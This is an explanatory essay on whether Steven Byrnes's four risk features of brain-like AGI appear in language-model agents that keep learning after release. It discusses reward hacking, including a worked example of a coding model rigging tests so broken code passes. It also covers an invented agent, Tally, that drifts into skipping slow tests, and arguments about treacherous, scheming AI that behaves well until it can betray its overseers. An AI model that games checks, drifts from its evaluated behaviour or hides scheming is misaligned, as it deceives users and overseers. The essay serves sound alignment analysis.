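# Which risk features of brain-like AGI appear in continually learning language-model agents

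## The four features and the systems they are checked against

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical form of artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do) that would use the main learning principles of the human brain. In early 2022, Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, published the first version of a series of essays on how people might use such a system safely. He classes brain-like AGI as a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. He expects it to be dangerous because of four features: its values come from an explicit reward function, those values can drift as it learns, it picks actions by predicting their consequences, and its training never ends, so there is no finished version to check before release.

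The AI products that companies sell in 2026 come from a different line of research. A language model learns to continue text. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, a context window (the limited stretch of text it can read at once) and often a memory, so that it can act over many steps. Imitative learning means learning to produce what the training text contains, with no reward for results. A system that learned only this way would lack most of the four features. But developers have added reinforcement learning on task results, explicit planning and, in some cases, learning after release. A language-model agent with any of these additions is called a hybrid agent.

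Whether the additions bring the four features depends partly on the facts and partly on how the features are defined. Almost every commercial language model was trained with a reward signal at some point, and almost every agent writes down something that looks like a plan. All four features could be defined loosely enough to apply to every system or strictly enough to apply to none.

### Brain-like AGI as Byrnes describes it

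In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), which announces a revision of the 2022 series, Byrnes describes the brain as running a variant of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented in software. A model-based system learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to choose what to do.

His account starts by dividing the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that the genome wires for particular jobs. He estimates that the first group (the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum) makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume. These parts emit useless signals at first and become useful only through experience within one lifetime. The second group is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and one of its jobs is to send the learning parts a signal for how well things are going. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson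 of Neuroscience* restates this division, comparing the cortex at the start to an untrained neural network and the hypothalamus and brainstem to a set of rules that evolution coded by hand.

Byrnes describes four components of the brain. The world model, mostly in the cortex, learns by predicting the next sensory input and correcting itself when the prediction is wrong. Its entries are unlabeled, so no one can look up where a given concept is stored. The planner, which Byrnes treats as part of the same system, proposes candidate thoughts. A thought in his sense can be a plan, a memory or an intention to stand up. The critic, in the striatum, estimates how much future reward a thought will lead to. The reward function supplies the signal that trains the critic.

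Suppose a person walking home as the sky darkens thinks of cutting across the park. The world model predicts rain and wet shoes. The critic has learned from earlier soakings, so its estimate is low, and the thought gives way to another, perhaps taking the longer route under the arcade. If that thought scores better, it persists and starts to control the person's movements. Byrnes holds that the brain makes such comparisons mostly one at a time, because two complete plans would need different activity patterns in the same neurons.

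The critic's learning resembles a standard method called temporal-difference learning. In the textbook version, the critic assigns each situation s a value V(s), the total reward it expects from there on, and after each step computes an error:

δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number slightly below one that discounts later rewards. When δ is positive, things went better than expected and V(s) goes up. Byrnes warns that the brain departs from this textbook version in several ways. Reward depends on what the animal is thinking as well as what it does, and the hypothalamus and brainstem can overrule the critic. For example, an animal that has learned to avoid a painfully salty taste may head straight for it once its body runs short of salt. Byrnes's interpretation is that the critic still gives the old, bad estimate, but the hardwired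 circuits override it because they receive a prediction of salt while the body needs salt.

Byrnes therefore argues that every human desire, including the wish for justice, traces back directly or indirectly to the reward function, which attaches a negative value to pain and a positive one to eating when hungry. He gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it. If its reward function always returned zero, MuZero would make random moves forever and never develop a concern for fairness. He also cites research on rodents, which has found small groups of hypothalamic cells that drive aggression and others that drive parenting. The MuZero argument is right about MuZero, but it applies to people only if the brain runs an algorithm of the same class, which his opponents dispute. Byrnes counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among those who accept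 that the cortex learns from scratch. He expects Steven Pinker and most evolutionary psychologists to reject this claim, since they think that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex.

The dispute doesn't matter much for a comparison with language models, because brain-like AGI is a class of algorithms that engineers could build even if the human cortex turned out to be full of innate modules. They would then have to fill what Byrnes (2026) calls the reward function slot in the source code. They could put anything there, but he thinks nobody yet knows what to write to keep the AGI from being callously indifferent to human welfare.

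This design does not separate training from use. When the system works out how two seemingly contradictory findings can both be true, it uses the same process, with the same lasting effect, in the laboratory and in its tenth year of work. The programmers choose what Byrnes calls a childhood environment. After that the system learns from the real world, which he expects to shape it more in the long run, much as grown children in a distant city settle into the habits that suit them there.

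### How a language-model agent is made

Developers build a language-model agent in stages, and most of the computation has traditionally gone into the earliest one, pretraining. The developer takes a neural network whose weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) are random, and trains it to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

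−Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it)

The sum contains no term for whether the text was true, kind or useful, so training produces an imitator, and one that learns in a way that would be strange for an animal. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), calls this process "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A person who watches someone skateboard learns a fact about that person, and takes up skateboarding only if something makes it appealing. A language model trained on a passage becomes more likely, without any motive, to output the letter that followed it.

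Preference training comes next. People or another AI system compare pairs of answers, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which answer the raters would choose. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This stage turns a model that continues text into an assistant that answers politely and declines some requests.

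Outcome-based reinforcement learning replaces the raters with a program that checks results. The model makes many attempts at a task such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a coding problem with a set of tests. Training raises the probability of each successful attempt as a whole, including its reasoning and tool use. The program checks only the final result, so it rewards a lucky guess or a trick as much as careful work. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets high reward in a way the designers did not want.

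The last ingredients, a scaffold and tools, lie outside the network. A scaffold is an ordinary program that places the instructions, any stored notes and the latest results in the context window, then calls the model. If the output contains a request to use a tool, such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the program runs out of budget.

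An animal's reward function is in its brain, where the hypothalamus keeps issuing reward for as long as the animal lives. A language model's reward code normally stays with the developer, so an agent that fixes a bug for a customer gets no reward signal for it. Reward during training has already shaped the model's weights, and how strongly it shaped them depends on the training objective.

### The reinforcement-learning objective

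Preference training and outcome-based reinforcement learning commonly use some version of one objective. For a prompt x and an output y, the developer looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The term E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, the average score of π's outputs. Maximizing it alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs, including any that score well only because of a flaw in the checker or the reward model. The second term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over π's own outputs of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and large when π often produces outputs that π_ref would almost never produce. β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Some developers set β to zero in outcome-based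 training, and then only the number and size of the training steps keep the model near its starting point.

With β above zero the objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The rest of the formula separates two factors that determine how likely the model is to produce an output. One is how likely the reference model was to produce it, which comes mainly from imitation, and the other is how well the output scores.

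Suppose a coding model is given a bug too hard for it to fix. Before reinforcement learning, it makes an honest attempt 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time it rigs the test so that the broken code passes. The honest attempts fail and score 0, while the rigged test scores 1. With β at 1, the exact solution puts the rate of rigging at about 2.7%. With β at 0.1, the rate is above 99%. Real training stops short of the exact solution, but the same reward function can still leave a model's behavior almost unchanged or overturn it, depending on how strongly training applies it.

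Byrnes thinks that imitation has so far mostly outweighed reinforcement learning. *Foom & Doom 2* illustrates this with somewhat made-up numbers for the chance that a model correctly answers a request for a difficult proof. He puts it at 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after preference training and 30% after outcome-based reinforcement learning. Pretraining accounts for about 156 of the 164 doublings in that probability, or 95%. Byrnes's own figure is 99%, which is also rough, and he adds that the balance could change if developers scale up outcome-based training far enough.

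Doublings are a reasonable measure of where competence comes from, because they count how much searching it took to find a good answer among all possible strings of text, but they are a poor measure of what a system favours. In the rigged-test example, the reward at β = 0.1 adds a little over 14 doublings to the odds of cheating, which is small compared with 156 but enough to reverse the choice. A model could get nearly all of its skill from imitation and still have its choices determined by reward in just those cases where a shortcut would not serve the user's purpose.

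### Continual learning and where it happens

An agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, the period in which people use it for real work. An update is persistent if it lasts beyond the session that produced it, or at least for as long as the lesson is useful. Meeting this definition is nearly a yes-or-no matter, but continual learners vary in how well they learn. That depends on how much they get out of each experience and on whether new learning damages old abilities (catastrophic forgetting).

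A language-model agent has five places to store an update. The weights are the closest equivalent to what changes in a brain. A developer can keep training all the weights, or a small add-on set, on records of the agent's work, but it is often unclear which parts of a record deserve reward, and careless training degrades existing skills. The context window can hold earlier attempts and their results, and the model can pick up a pattern from them without any change to its weights. What it picks up this way is usually lost when the session ends, though a session that ran for months would last long enough to matter.

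Memory banks keep material outside the model and bring it into the context window when it seems relevant. Many hold plain text, such as notes on a codebase, a user's preferences or written procedures. Others hold arrays of numbers that feed directly into the network's internal state. A person can audit the text far more easily than the numbers. The scaffold can also change, for example in when it prompts the model to plan or how it splits up a task. The tools can change too, because an agent can save the scripts it writes, both useful and bad, and call them again later.

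People often write to all these places by hand. A manager's edit to an instruction file is a persistent update, but the agent did not learn it from its own work.

Byrnes somewhat overstates a real contrast when he describes the brain as having a single process and a language model as having two, one that changes weights in training and one that changes only passing activity in use. Brains also have a short-lived working memory alongside lasting changes in their synapses. The firmer difference is that part of what passes through a person's working memory reshapes long-term memory without anyone arranging it, whereas in most language-model agents, what is learned in the context window doesn't change the weights unless a developer sets up a training run.

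### Four tests

Each feature has a test that a system can fail. A system counts as having explicit reward if it has a reward signal and that signal accounts for most of what the system favours. It shows value drift if experience in deployment causes lasting changes in its value-relevant behaviour (what it does when goals or norms conflict) that the developer did not choose. It counts as planning if it computes predicted outcomes and those predictions determine its action. It has the fourth feature, the lack of a fixed boundary between training and use, if the system in use differs from the system that somebody evaluated.

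| Feature | Present | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | A reward signal shapes the system and accounts for most of what it favours | A reward signal shapes the system, but imitation accounts for as much or more | No reward signal shapes the system |
| Value drift | Experience in use lastingly changes what the agent favours when goals or norms conflict, across many kinds of task, and the developer did not choose this | The change goes away when someone deletes a stored item, or stays within the kind of task that caused it | Experience changes only knowledge and skill, or the developer chose the change |
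| Planning | Predicted outcomes decide most consequential actions | Predicted outcomes decide some of these actions, and habit or imitation decides the rest | The system makes no such predictions, or they have no effect on what it does |
| No fixed boundary | Learning in use changes the system, weights included, between one evaluation and the next | The weights stay as evaluated while memory, scaffold or tools change | The system in use is the one that somebody evaluated |

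The grades apply to a whole system, including its memory and tools, rather than to the language model alone. They don't measure how dangerous the system is, since a chess program easily passes the planning test but poses no threat.

Some of the dividing lines are conventions. It is reasonable to count a change in memory as only partial loss of the boundary, because the evaluation still describes the agent's largest component. But a single bad note in memory could change the agent's behavior more than a night of further training would.

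Tally, an invented coding agent, illustrates how the tests work. Its developer pretrained a model, gave it preference training and then trained it on programming tasks with outcome-based reinforcement learning. Evaluators examined Tally in March with an empty memory. In April a software company began using it to work on invoicing code, and Tally started keeping a file of notes for itself. By September the file held 140 notes, and Tally had saved three scripts.

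Tally's history includes two reward signals, so its grade for explicit reward is at least partial. To find out how much the rewards account for Tally's choices, the developer can give the same choices to copies of the model saved before each training stage. Suppose the copies from before and after outcome-based training both leave customer records alone and report failures openly, and differ mainly in how often they edit a test to get a pass. If a copy with no reinforcement learning, given a few examples of an assistant at work, also makes most of the same choices, imitation accounts for most of what Tally favours and the grade stays at partial. The grade would rise to present if most of those choices changed along with the reward. The comparison can't be used to tell whether Tally is reward-seeking, meaning that it picks actions because it expects them to score well with a grader, since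 reward can shape a system's habits without the system aiming at reward.

In May several users complain about delays, and Tally adds a note to its file to run the slow integration tests only on request. In August a change to the tax rounding arrives with a deadline, and Tally delivers it without those tests, which it would have run in April. Tally now settles the conflict between speed and caution differently because of its experience. The change has lasted for months, and the developer had no part in it. Deleting the note restores the old behaviour, so this is partial value drift. A note about which folder holds the tax tables would not be drift. If a manager had typed the note about the slow tests, Tally would only have been following an instruction.

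Before editing the rounding function, Tally writes out two possible repairs, predicts that the simpler one would break the year-end report, and carries out the other. The written reasoning is weak evidence of planning, because programmers write sentences like these and a model trained on their text may produce them whatever actually determines its choice. A better test changes only the prediction. The company gives Tally the same task but adds that the year-end report no longer uses the function. If Tally now chooses the simpler repair, the prediction determined its choice. Suppose it does, but in similar trials on other tasks, such as choosing which library to depend on, it picks the common option whatever it has predicted. Planning then counts as partial, because in Byrnes's picture of the brain a critic evaluates every thought, so expected results influence every choice, however small.

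The March evaluation covered Tally's weights, which have not changed, but none of the 140 notes or the three scripts, so the boundary test is also graded partial. If the developer started retraining the weights every night on the edits that customers accepted, as at least one coding product already does on a similar schedule, the March results would describe weights that no customer is using. The grade for the missing boundary would then change from partial to present. Two other grades would also need review. Customer approval would become a reward signal that never switches off, which is much closer to the hypothalamus than a checker used only in the laboratory. And if customers tend to accept fast work, the retraining could build the habit of skipping slow tests into the weights, and deleting the note would no longer remove it.

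## The argument that reward-driven learning produces ruthless agents

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it. He means that it would lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its goals, and would not care whether anyone, including its programmers, lived or died. He argues this in *Foom & Doom 2* and in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), an imagined dialogue with an optimist about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human abilities.

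Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI would get its competence from reward. Watching people would teach it facts about them but would not make it want to behave as they do. It would therefore value kindness for its own sake only if its reward function made kindness rewarding, and he says nobody yet knows how to write such a function. He agrees that the language models he had seen by early 2026 were mostly not ruthless, but he thinks this is because they got their competence from imitation.

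### Two sources of competence

Suppose an AI founds a company and runs it well for years. Random actions would almost never achieve this, so some process must have picked out the actions that worked. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is consequentialism, in which the AI has desires about how the future turns out and searches for actions that fulfil them. The other is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same.

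Reinforcement learning and model-based planning are consequentialist, since both look for actions that maximise an objective by any available means. Byrnes calls them "ruthless-ifiers" because they can find harmful ways to meet harmless-sounding objectives. If the objective is that a person should be happy, the search looks for whatever makes this most probable, which might be drugging the person by force. If the objective penalises lying, the agent learns to avoid being caught lying. Researchers saw small versions of this problem long before chatbots, such as a Tetris program that paused the game indefinitely so that it could never lose. Byrnes does not object to ruthlessness in programs that play chess or design chips, because they have little scope to harm anyone.

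When a reader asked why there should be only two explanations, Byrnes replied that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but that if another approach seemed likely to reach superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is weak support for a premise the argument relies on so heavily. Both explanations can also apply to the same system, as in a hybrid agent, so it matters how much of the agent's behaviour comes from each.

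### Watching people without wanting to be like them

Byrnes illustrates the premise about observation with an agent that has no social instincts and watches a man named Ahmed stand in a queue. After a few minutes Ahmed gets ice cream, and nobody minds. The agent has learned a way to get ice cream and will join the queue if it already wanted some, but seeing that Ahmed wants ice cream doesn't make the agent want it. Understanding other minds doesn't make an agent care about other people either, since hunters and soldiers also think about what their targets know and want. Byrnes adds that psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others have ended up teaching them to fake empathy better.

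If Byrnes is right, a record of good conduct is poor evidence that such an agent will keep behaving well. It might cooperate in the 95% of situations where cooperating serves its goals and stop in the other 5%. Byrnes thinks people find this hard to believe because nearly everyone they know follows norms partly out of care for the norms themselves.

Humans are an obvious exception to the argument, since on Byrnes's account they also learn from reward. He answers that the human reward function includes social instincts, which make compassion and fitting in rewarding in themselves. He guesses that the genome's recipe for these instincts is equivalent to a few dozen or a few hundred lines of code, and part of his research is trying to work out what those lines are. One reader doubted that people are kind without incentives. Byrnes asked him to imagine an elderly woman alone with her dying daughter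 in a house cut off by a blizzard, where nobody will ever learn what she does. He predicted that more than 90% of mothers would comfort the daughter.

The exception shows that reinforcement learning does not always produce ruthless agents. Whether it does depends on what engineers put in the reward function, and Byrnes thinks a safe design probably exists. He says "probably" because human kindness might also require a human body and a childhood in a human community, which would be hard to arrange for an AI.

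The obvious design is to train a classifier on examples of good and bad behaviour and use its score as the reward. Byrnes expects this to fail because a score based on visible behaviour can't distinguish an agent that behaves well from one that hides its bad behaviour well. A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that humans evolved under the same limitation. Our ancestors also judged one another mostly by behaviour, yet most people are not sociopaths, perhaps because faking affection for years is hard among people who are good at spotting it. The overseers of an AI would have further advantages, such as being able to see everything it does and rerun a situation with details changed.

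Byrnes answers that a clever enough schemer can imitate any kindness that benefits it. He thinks evolution produced real affection because it had no way to build in a direct drive for more grandchildren, and because people are too poor at long-term planning to have used one well. He also thinks pretending takes little mental effort, since people can discuss a television character and the actor who plays the part in the same conversation without mixing them up. The two sides differ mainly over whether oversight can improve as fast as the agents do. The reader conceded that there would be trouble if it can't.

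### What reward does to an agent

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 against the related view that agents trained on reward will come to want reward itself. He pointed out that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its responses to them. The robot may later work out what the button does, but training has never strengthened any thought about pressing it. It even has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would retrain it to stop tidying up.

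Turner also rejected the reply that training on reward must select for agents that want reward. Such training selects equally for agents that want anything that always accompanies reward, such as a tidy room. Evolution selected for genes that spread, but it produced people who care about friends, food and music.

How broadly Turner's analysis applies is in dispute. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern Branwen had argued the opposite for a broad range of algorithms. Turner's analysis mainly covered model-free methods, which adjust behaviour directly without learning a model of the world to plan with, and a brain-like AGI would be model-based. Turner has since corrected his assumption that the learner starts out with no idea of reward, since a language model has read about reward long before its reinforcement learning begins. A thought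 about scoring well can therefore be present from the start, but experiments are needed to find out whether training strengthens it.

Byrnes's conclusion doesn't require an agent that wants reward. A robot that cared only about tidiness would be ruthless in his sense. But Turner's argument casts doubt on Byrnes's earlier step from a harmless objective to its extreme form. If rewarding honest reports builds a habit of honesty, the agent may never start calculating which lies would go undetected.

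Byrnes has a reason to expect such habits not to last. In *Foom & Doom 2* he says that a brain-like agent judges its plans with a learned critic, which can misjudge any plan unlike those the agent has tried. But the reward function keeps operating, so if a lie does lead to reward, the critic's estimate of lying goes up. A mistaken estimate survives only if the agent does something irreversible before the correction arrives, or deliberately avoids the experience that would correct it, as people do when they refuse to try an addictive drug. A language model normally has no such process to weaken its habits once training is over.

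### Why imitation changes the argument

The premise that Ahmed illustrates does not hold for pretraining, which turns what people wrote directly into what the model does. Byrnes thinks the model picks up human desires and habits along with the behaviour, because they shaped the text. He therefore finds it reasonable to infer from a current model's kind words that it is not secretly plotting, as one would with a person.

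Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, is less reassured. He compares a language model to an actress behind a mask, who works out what her character would say but may have aims of her own. Byrnes replies that this comparison wrongly assumes a pretrained model predicts the way people do. People can expect something and then decide separately what to do about it, but the model's prediction is its output.

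In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation more fully. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. They argue that an AI that took control and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person, which training for accuracy discourages. They also answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion.

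One of the six arguments, which Cohen and Hutter trace to Yudkowsky, is that a model must contain a planner to imitate people who plan, and that this planner will discover that power over humans serves its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that imitating people takes only the sort of planning people do, which is decent but a bit lazy. They add that a planner inside the network only passes its result to the rest of the network. It might compute which emails would get a computer factory built, but the emails have no effect unless something sends them. Tools weaken this second reply, since a scaffold will send an email that the model writes. The first reply still applies, because a good imitator would write the emails a person would write.

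Another of the six is about a hidden schemer that imitates people faithfully during training and waits for release. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a schemer's only job in training would be to approve the output of the part of the network that does the imitating. Constant approval contributes nothing, so training should repurpose the schemer's part of the network for something that improves predictions. They admit that this argument is not conclusive.

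Their main argument also has a gap. No person has ever been offered easy and total power over everyone else, so human text doesn't show what people do with it, and an imitator in that position would have to extrapolate. More importantly for present systems, the conclusion applies only to pure imitators, and commercial agents have been trained further.

### What later training selects

Byrnes illustrates the further training with three pie charts, one for each stage. Each chart divides a model's behaviour into lasting kindness, treacherous kindness that ends when the model gets a chance to betray someone, and incoherent or bad-tempered output. After pretraining, lasting kindness is far more common than treacherous kindness, because nice people in internet text seldom turn into callous backstabbers, but there is also a lot of incoherence. Preference training removes most of the incoherence,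 and both kinds of kindness grow in proportion because raters can't tell them apart. Outcome-based reinforcement learning then rewards success however the model achieves it, and in the last chart Byrnes draws the treacherous slice growing while everything else shrinks.

The exact solution of the reinforcement-learning objective gives the same pattern. For two ways of behaving, a and b, it implies

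π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

When raters score a and b equally, the exponent is zero and the ratio keeps its pretrained value. When a faulty checker scores cheating above honest work, the ratio shifts towards cheating, as it did with the rigged test. A checker that catches and penalises cheating shifts the ratio towards honest work. Byrnes makes a similar point when he describes an exchange rate between gains in competence and increases in the ratio of treachery to kindness. Better checkers would make those increases smaller, though he doesn't know whether they could eliminate them.

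The charts are illustrations and don't plot measured data. Byrnes based the last one partly on his general argument and partly on reports from heavy users that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones. He also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both admitted using training environments with bugs that let models succeed by cheating. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* pointed out that after users saw Anthropic's Claude 3.7 gaming its tasks, the company worked on the problem and Claude 4 did so much less. Byrnes replied that developers can fix any misconduct they can see, and that his concern is a model that behaves well until it can do something irreversible. The best evidence then available could not test this prediction, so it rests on theory.

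### Counting competence in bits

Byrnes's invented figures for a difficult proof can be split by stage, with each doubling of the chance of success counted as one bit.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits added | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | log₂(10⁴⁷) ≈ 156 | 95% |
| Preference training | 1% | log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 | 2% |
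| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 30% | log₂(30) ≈ 4.9 | 3% |

Pretraining's share depends mostly on the starting chance, which is a guess. If that chance were about 10⁻²⁴⁸ and the gains from later training stayed the same, pretraining's share would be the 99% that Byrnes states. A long proof could easily start out that improbable.

More seriously, later training can add very little under this measure. If a model already succeeds once in a thousand attempts, further training can add at most log₂(1000), or about 10 bits, because the model would then succeed every time. Even with perfect reinforcement learning, pretraining would still account for 94% of the total.

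Ten bits would still be enough to reverse a choice such as whether to rig a test, because pretraining leaves many competent responses within a few bits of one another. Byrnes describes later training as "privileging some pretrained behavioral patterns over other pretrained behavioral patterns". Such training could account for much of a model's trustworthiness even if it accounts for little of its capability.

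The penalty for moving away from the reference model gives limited protection. If a model always does something its reference model does one time in a thousand, its divergence is ln(1000), about 6.9, so the penalty is 6.9β however harmful the behaviour is. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) examines the case where the reference model is a Bayesian predictor of a trustworthy person's behaviour, spreading probability over every explanation the data allow. It shows that the penalty then no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. A predictor that is uncertain what the trusted person would do has to leave some probability on things that person would never do, and a reward-driven agent can move to those behaviours with little penalty. Cohen and Hutter's confidence in imitation evidently doesn't extend to an imitator that has gone through reinforcement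 learning.

*Foom & Doom 2* considers the objection that a language model optimised too hard against its reward model just produces harmless gibberish, such as one word repeated endlessly. Byrnes agrees about preference training, because the model's ability came from pretraining and too much optimisation damages it. But a brain-like AGI's ability comes from reinforcement learning, so strong optimisation against a badly chosen reward would produce a capable agent with strange goals. Outcome-based training of language models falls somewhere between these cases, since it makes models better at proofs and code.

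### Pursuing goals without being ruthless

A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* proposed that character training, which aims to give a model stable traits and values, could produce agents that pursue ambitious goals as good scientists and entrepreneurs do. People often work hard at a subgoal that fits their values, and they tend to notice when the result conflicts with what they cared about. The reader thought such a character had an over 50% chance of lasting, as long as developers kept up the character training. Byrnes doubted that the character could survive unlimited further learning.

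Byrnes accepts that an agent can pursue goals without being ruthless. *Foom & Doom 2* defines consequentialist preferences as preferences about the state of the world after a course of action is over, or long after. Other preferences can concern what happens along the way. An AI that wants a certain person to end up with power might lock that person somewhere safe, gather all the power it can and hand it over later. An AI that wants the person to have power the whole time can't do this, and would presumably let the person correct it. Byrnes thinks that a superintelligence could have preferences of both kinds, and that it wouldn't have to treat the second kind as rules to get around. It could put its full intelligence into satisfying them, as someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend does with friendship.

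Some commenters thought such preferences might not last. A person disgusted by insects will happily let someone else pick them up, and an AI averse to doing something itself might likewise build a successor without that aversion. Others replied that integrity and loyalty differ from disgust, because a person who values honesty would want their successor to be honest too. Engineers building a brain-like AGI would first have to create these preferences through the reward function. A language model gets at least an imitation of them from human text, which would last unless later training removed it.

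### How much of the argument applies to language models

Language models, like any system, need a source for their competence, but the argument's premise that reward is that source was mostly false when Byrnes wrote in mid-2025. He noted that preference training used far less computation than pretraining, and he believed that outcome-based training spent most of its computation generating attempts and made relatively few changes to the weights. By February 2026 a commenter had objected that the share of reinforcement learning kept growing and that older findings might not hold for long. Byrnes answered a similar challenge by saying that the share of computation is the wrong measure. In his view, the premise becomes true only when reinforcement learning has so much influence that the effects of pretraining are irrelevant.

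The premise about observation is false of any model that retains behaviour learned from human text. More reinforcement learning could weaken that behaviour without making the premise fully true. The last premise, that the reward function does not reward kindness, is already true of training in which the reward comes from a program that checks proofs or runs software tests. It is false of preference training, which rewards kindness, at least as it appears to raters.

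Byrnes expects one of two futures. In one, language models continue to rely mainly on imitation and never reach superintelligence, but some other kind of AI does. In the other, developers take language models far beyond human data by making them consequentialist, which also makes them ruthless. Good behaviour in present models is compatible with both futures, so it isn't evidence against his view. When asked what would be, he named three results that would leave him "confused", which he called weaker than changing his mind. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a decent model from random weights using only outcome-based reinforcement learning. He would probably be confused if a model stayed decent after so much of this training that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. He might be confused if reinforcement learning produced results that the pretrained model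 had only around a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing, even with the best sampling methods. This would mean that reinforcement learning had supplied about 332 bits, compared with about 5 in his example of the proof.

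## Predictions for a language model that keeps learning

Developers normally stop training a language model before they release it, so what it learned from human text doesn't change while people use it. Byrnes is pessimistic mainly about models that would keep learning. He accepts that current models understand a great deal, but doubts that they could keep adding to human knowledge for long without a kind of learning that would erode their human-like values. Other writers expect agents to learn on the job mostly by keeping notes, which would change their values less, or at least more visibly.

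### The sealed box

Byrnes asks what would happen if someone sealed millions of language models in a box with a simulated world to live in, then opened it thousands of years later. Humanity has in effect been through this. Since 30,000 BC, people have invented writing, mathematics and industry with much the same brains and no outside training data. To match this, the models would have to store their discoveries and build on them.

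They could write textbooks on the new fields and keep them in an enormous context window. Byrnes thinks this would fail, because language models cope badly with a large body of interlocking ideas when their training data contained nothing like it. He imagines removing linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training text and then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Nobody had run this experiment when he proposed it.

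The other possibility is to retrain the models on what they discover. Some rule must then decide which new ideas go into the training data. If the models keep whatever seems right to them, they will sometimes keep a mistake. Retraining will make them more confident of it, and it will lead them into further mistakes. Byrnes concludes that the rule has to select ideas by whether they work. But such a rule amounts to an objective, and he expects centuries of training on an objective to produce agents that pursue it ruthlessly. Meanwhile, the new material would grow towards 100% of the training data, and the kindness that came from pretraining would fade.

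One reader suggested that each generation of models could write the pretraining data for the next, much as people teach their children. Byrnes replied that this amounts to a model retraining itself, because the models would still need a way to tell good ideas from bad ones.

The argument supports the need for a rule better than it supports a prediction of how the rule would affect values. People also kept the ideas that worked, and most did not become ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to the social instincts in the human reward function. Another reader pointed out that a language model already has an imitation of those instincts, and asked why it couldn't rely on that imitation when deciding what to keep. Byrnes answered that enough retraining would dilute the imitation too. A simple calculation shows when that would happen.

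### Training a model on its own output

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and with B the other 40%. Its developer collects a very large number of its answers, trains the model on them, and repeats the process. The outcome depends on the temperature T, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the likelier answers. If the model gives answer y the probability p(y), then sampling at temperature T produces y with probability

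q(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(y′)^(1/T)

The sum runs over all possible answers, so the probabilities add up to one. With unlimited samples and perfect training, the retrained model reproduces the proportions in its training data, and q becomes the new p.

At temperature 1, q equals p, so the probabilities never change. At temperature 0.5, the exponent is 2, so each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. After one round, the probability of A is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. At temperature 2, each round takes square roots and rescales, so the probabilities of the two answers move towards 0.5 each.

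| Round | Probability of A at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

At temperature 0.5 the model becomes nearly certain of A without learning anything about whether A is true. This makes its answers correct more often if A is right, but entrenches an error if A is wrong. Byrnes at first said that a model retrained on its own words would collapse into repeating itself, then accepted a reader's correction that in the ideal limit this happens only at temperatures below 1.

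In real training, however, the temperature applies to each token rather than to whole answers, and developers have a limited number of samples. An answer that a model gives 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 samples. If it doesn't appear, thorough training on those samples could remove it permanently.

An outside check changes the result because it adds information the model didn't have. Suppose B is the right answer, and a checker keeps every B but only one A in five. At temperature 1, B's share of the surviving answers is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.12), or 77%, after one round and 94% after two. The model ends up favoring the answer to which it initially gave a lower probability, even though the checker makes mistakes. The check could be a program that verifies proofs, a laboratory experiment or a human reviewer. Curating data has the same effect if the curator removes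 bad answers more often than good ones. Byrnes thinks that a model could also gain a little by training only on its finished work and discarding its rough reasoning, but that without an outside check its errors would eventually outweigh this gain.

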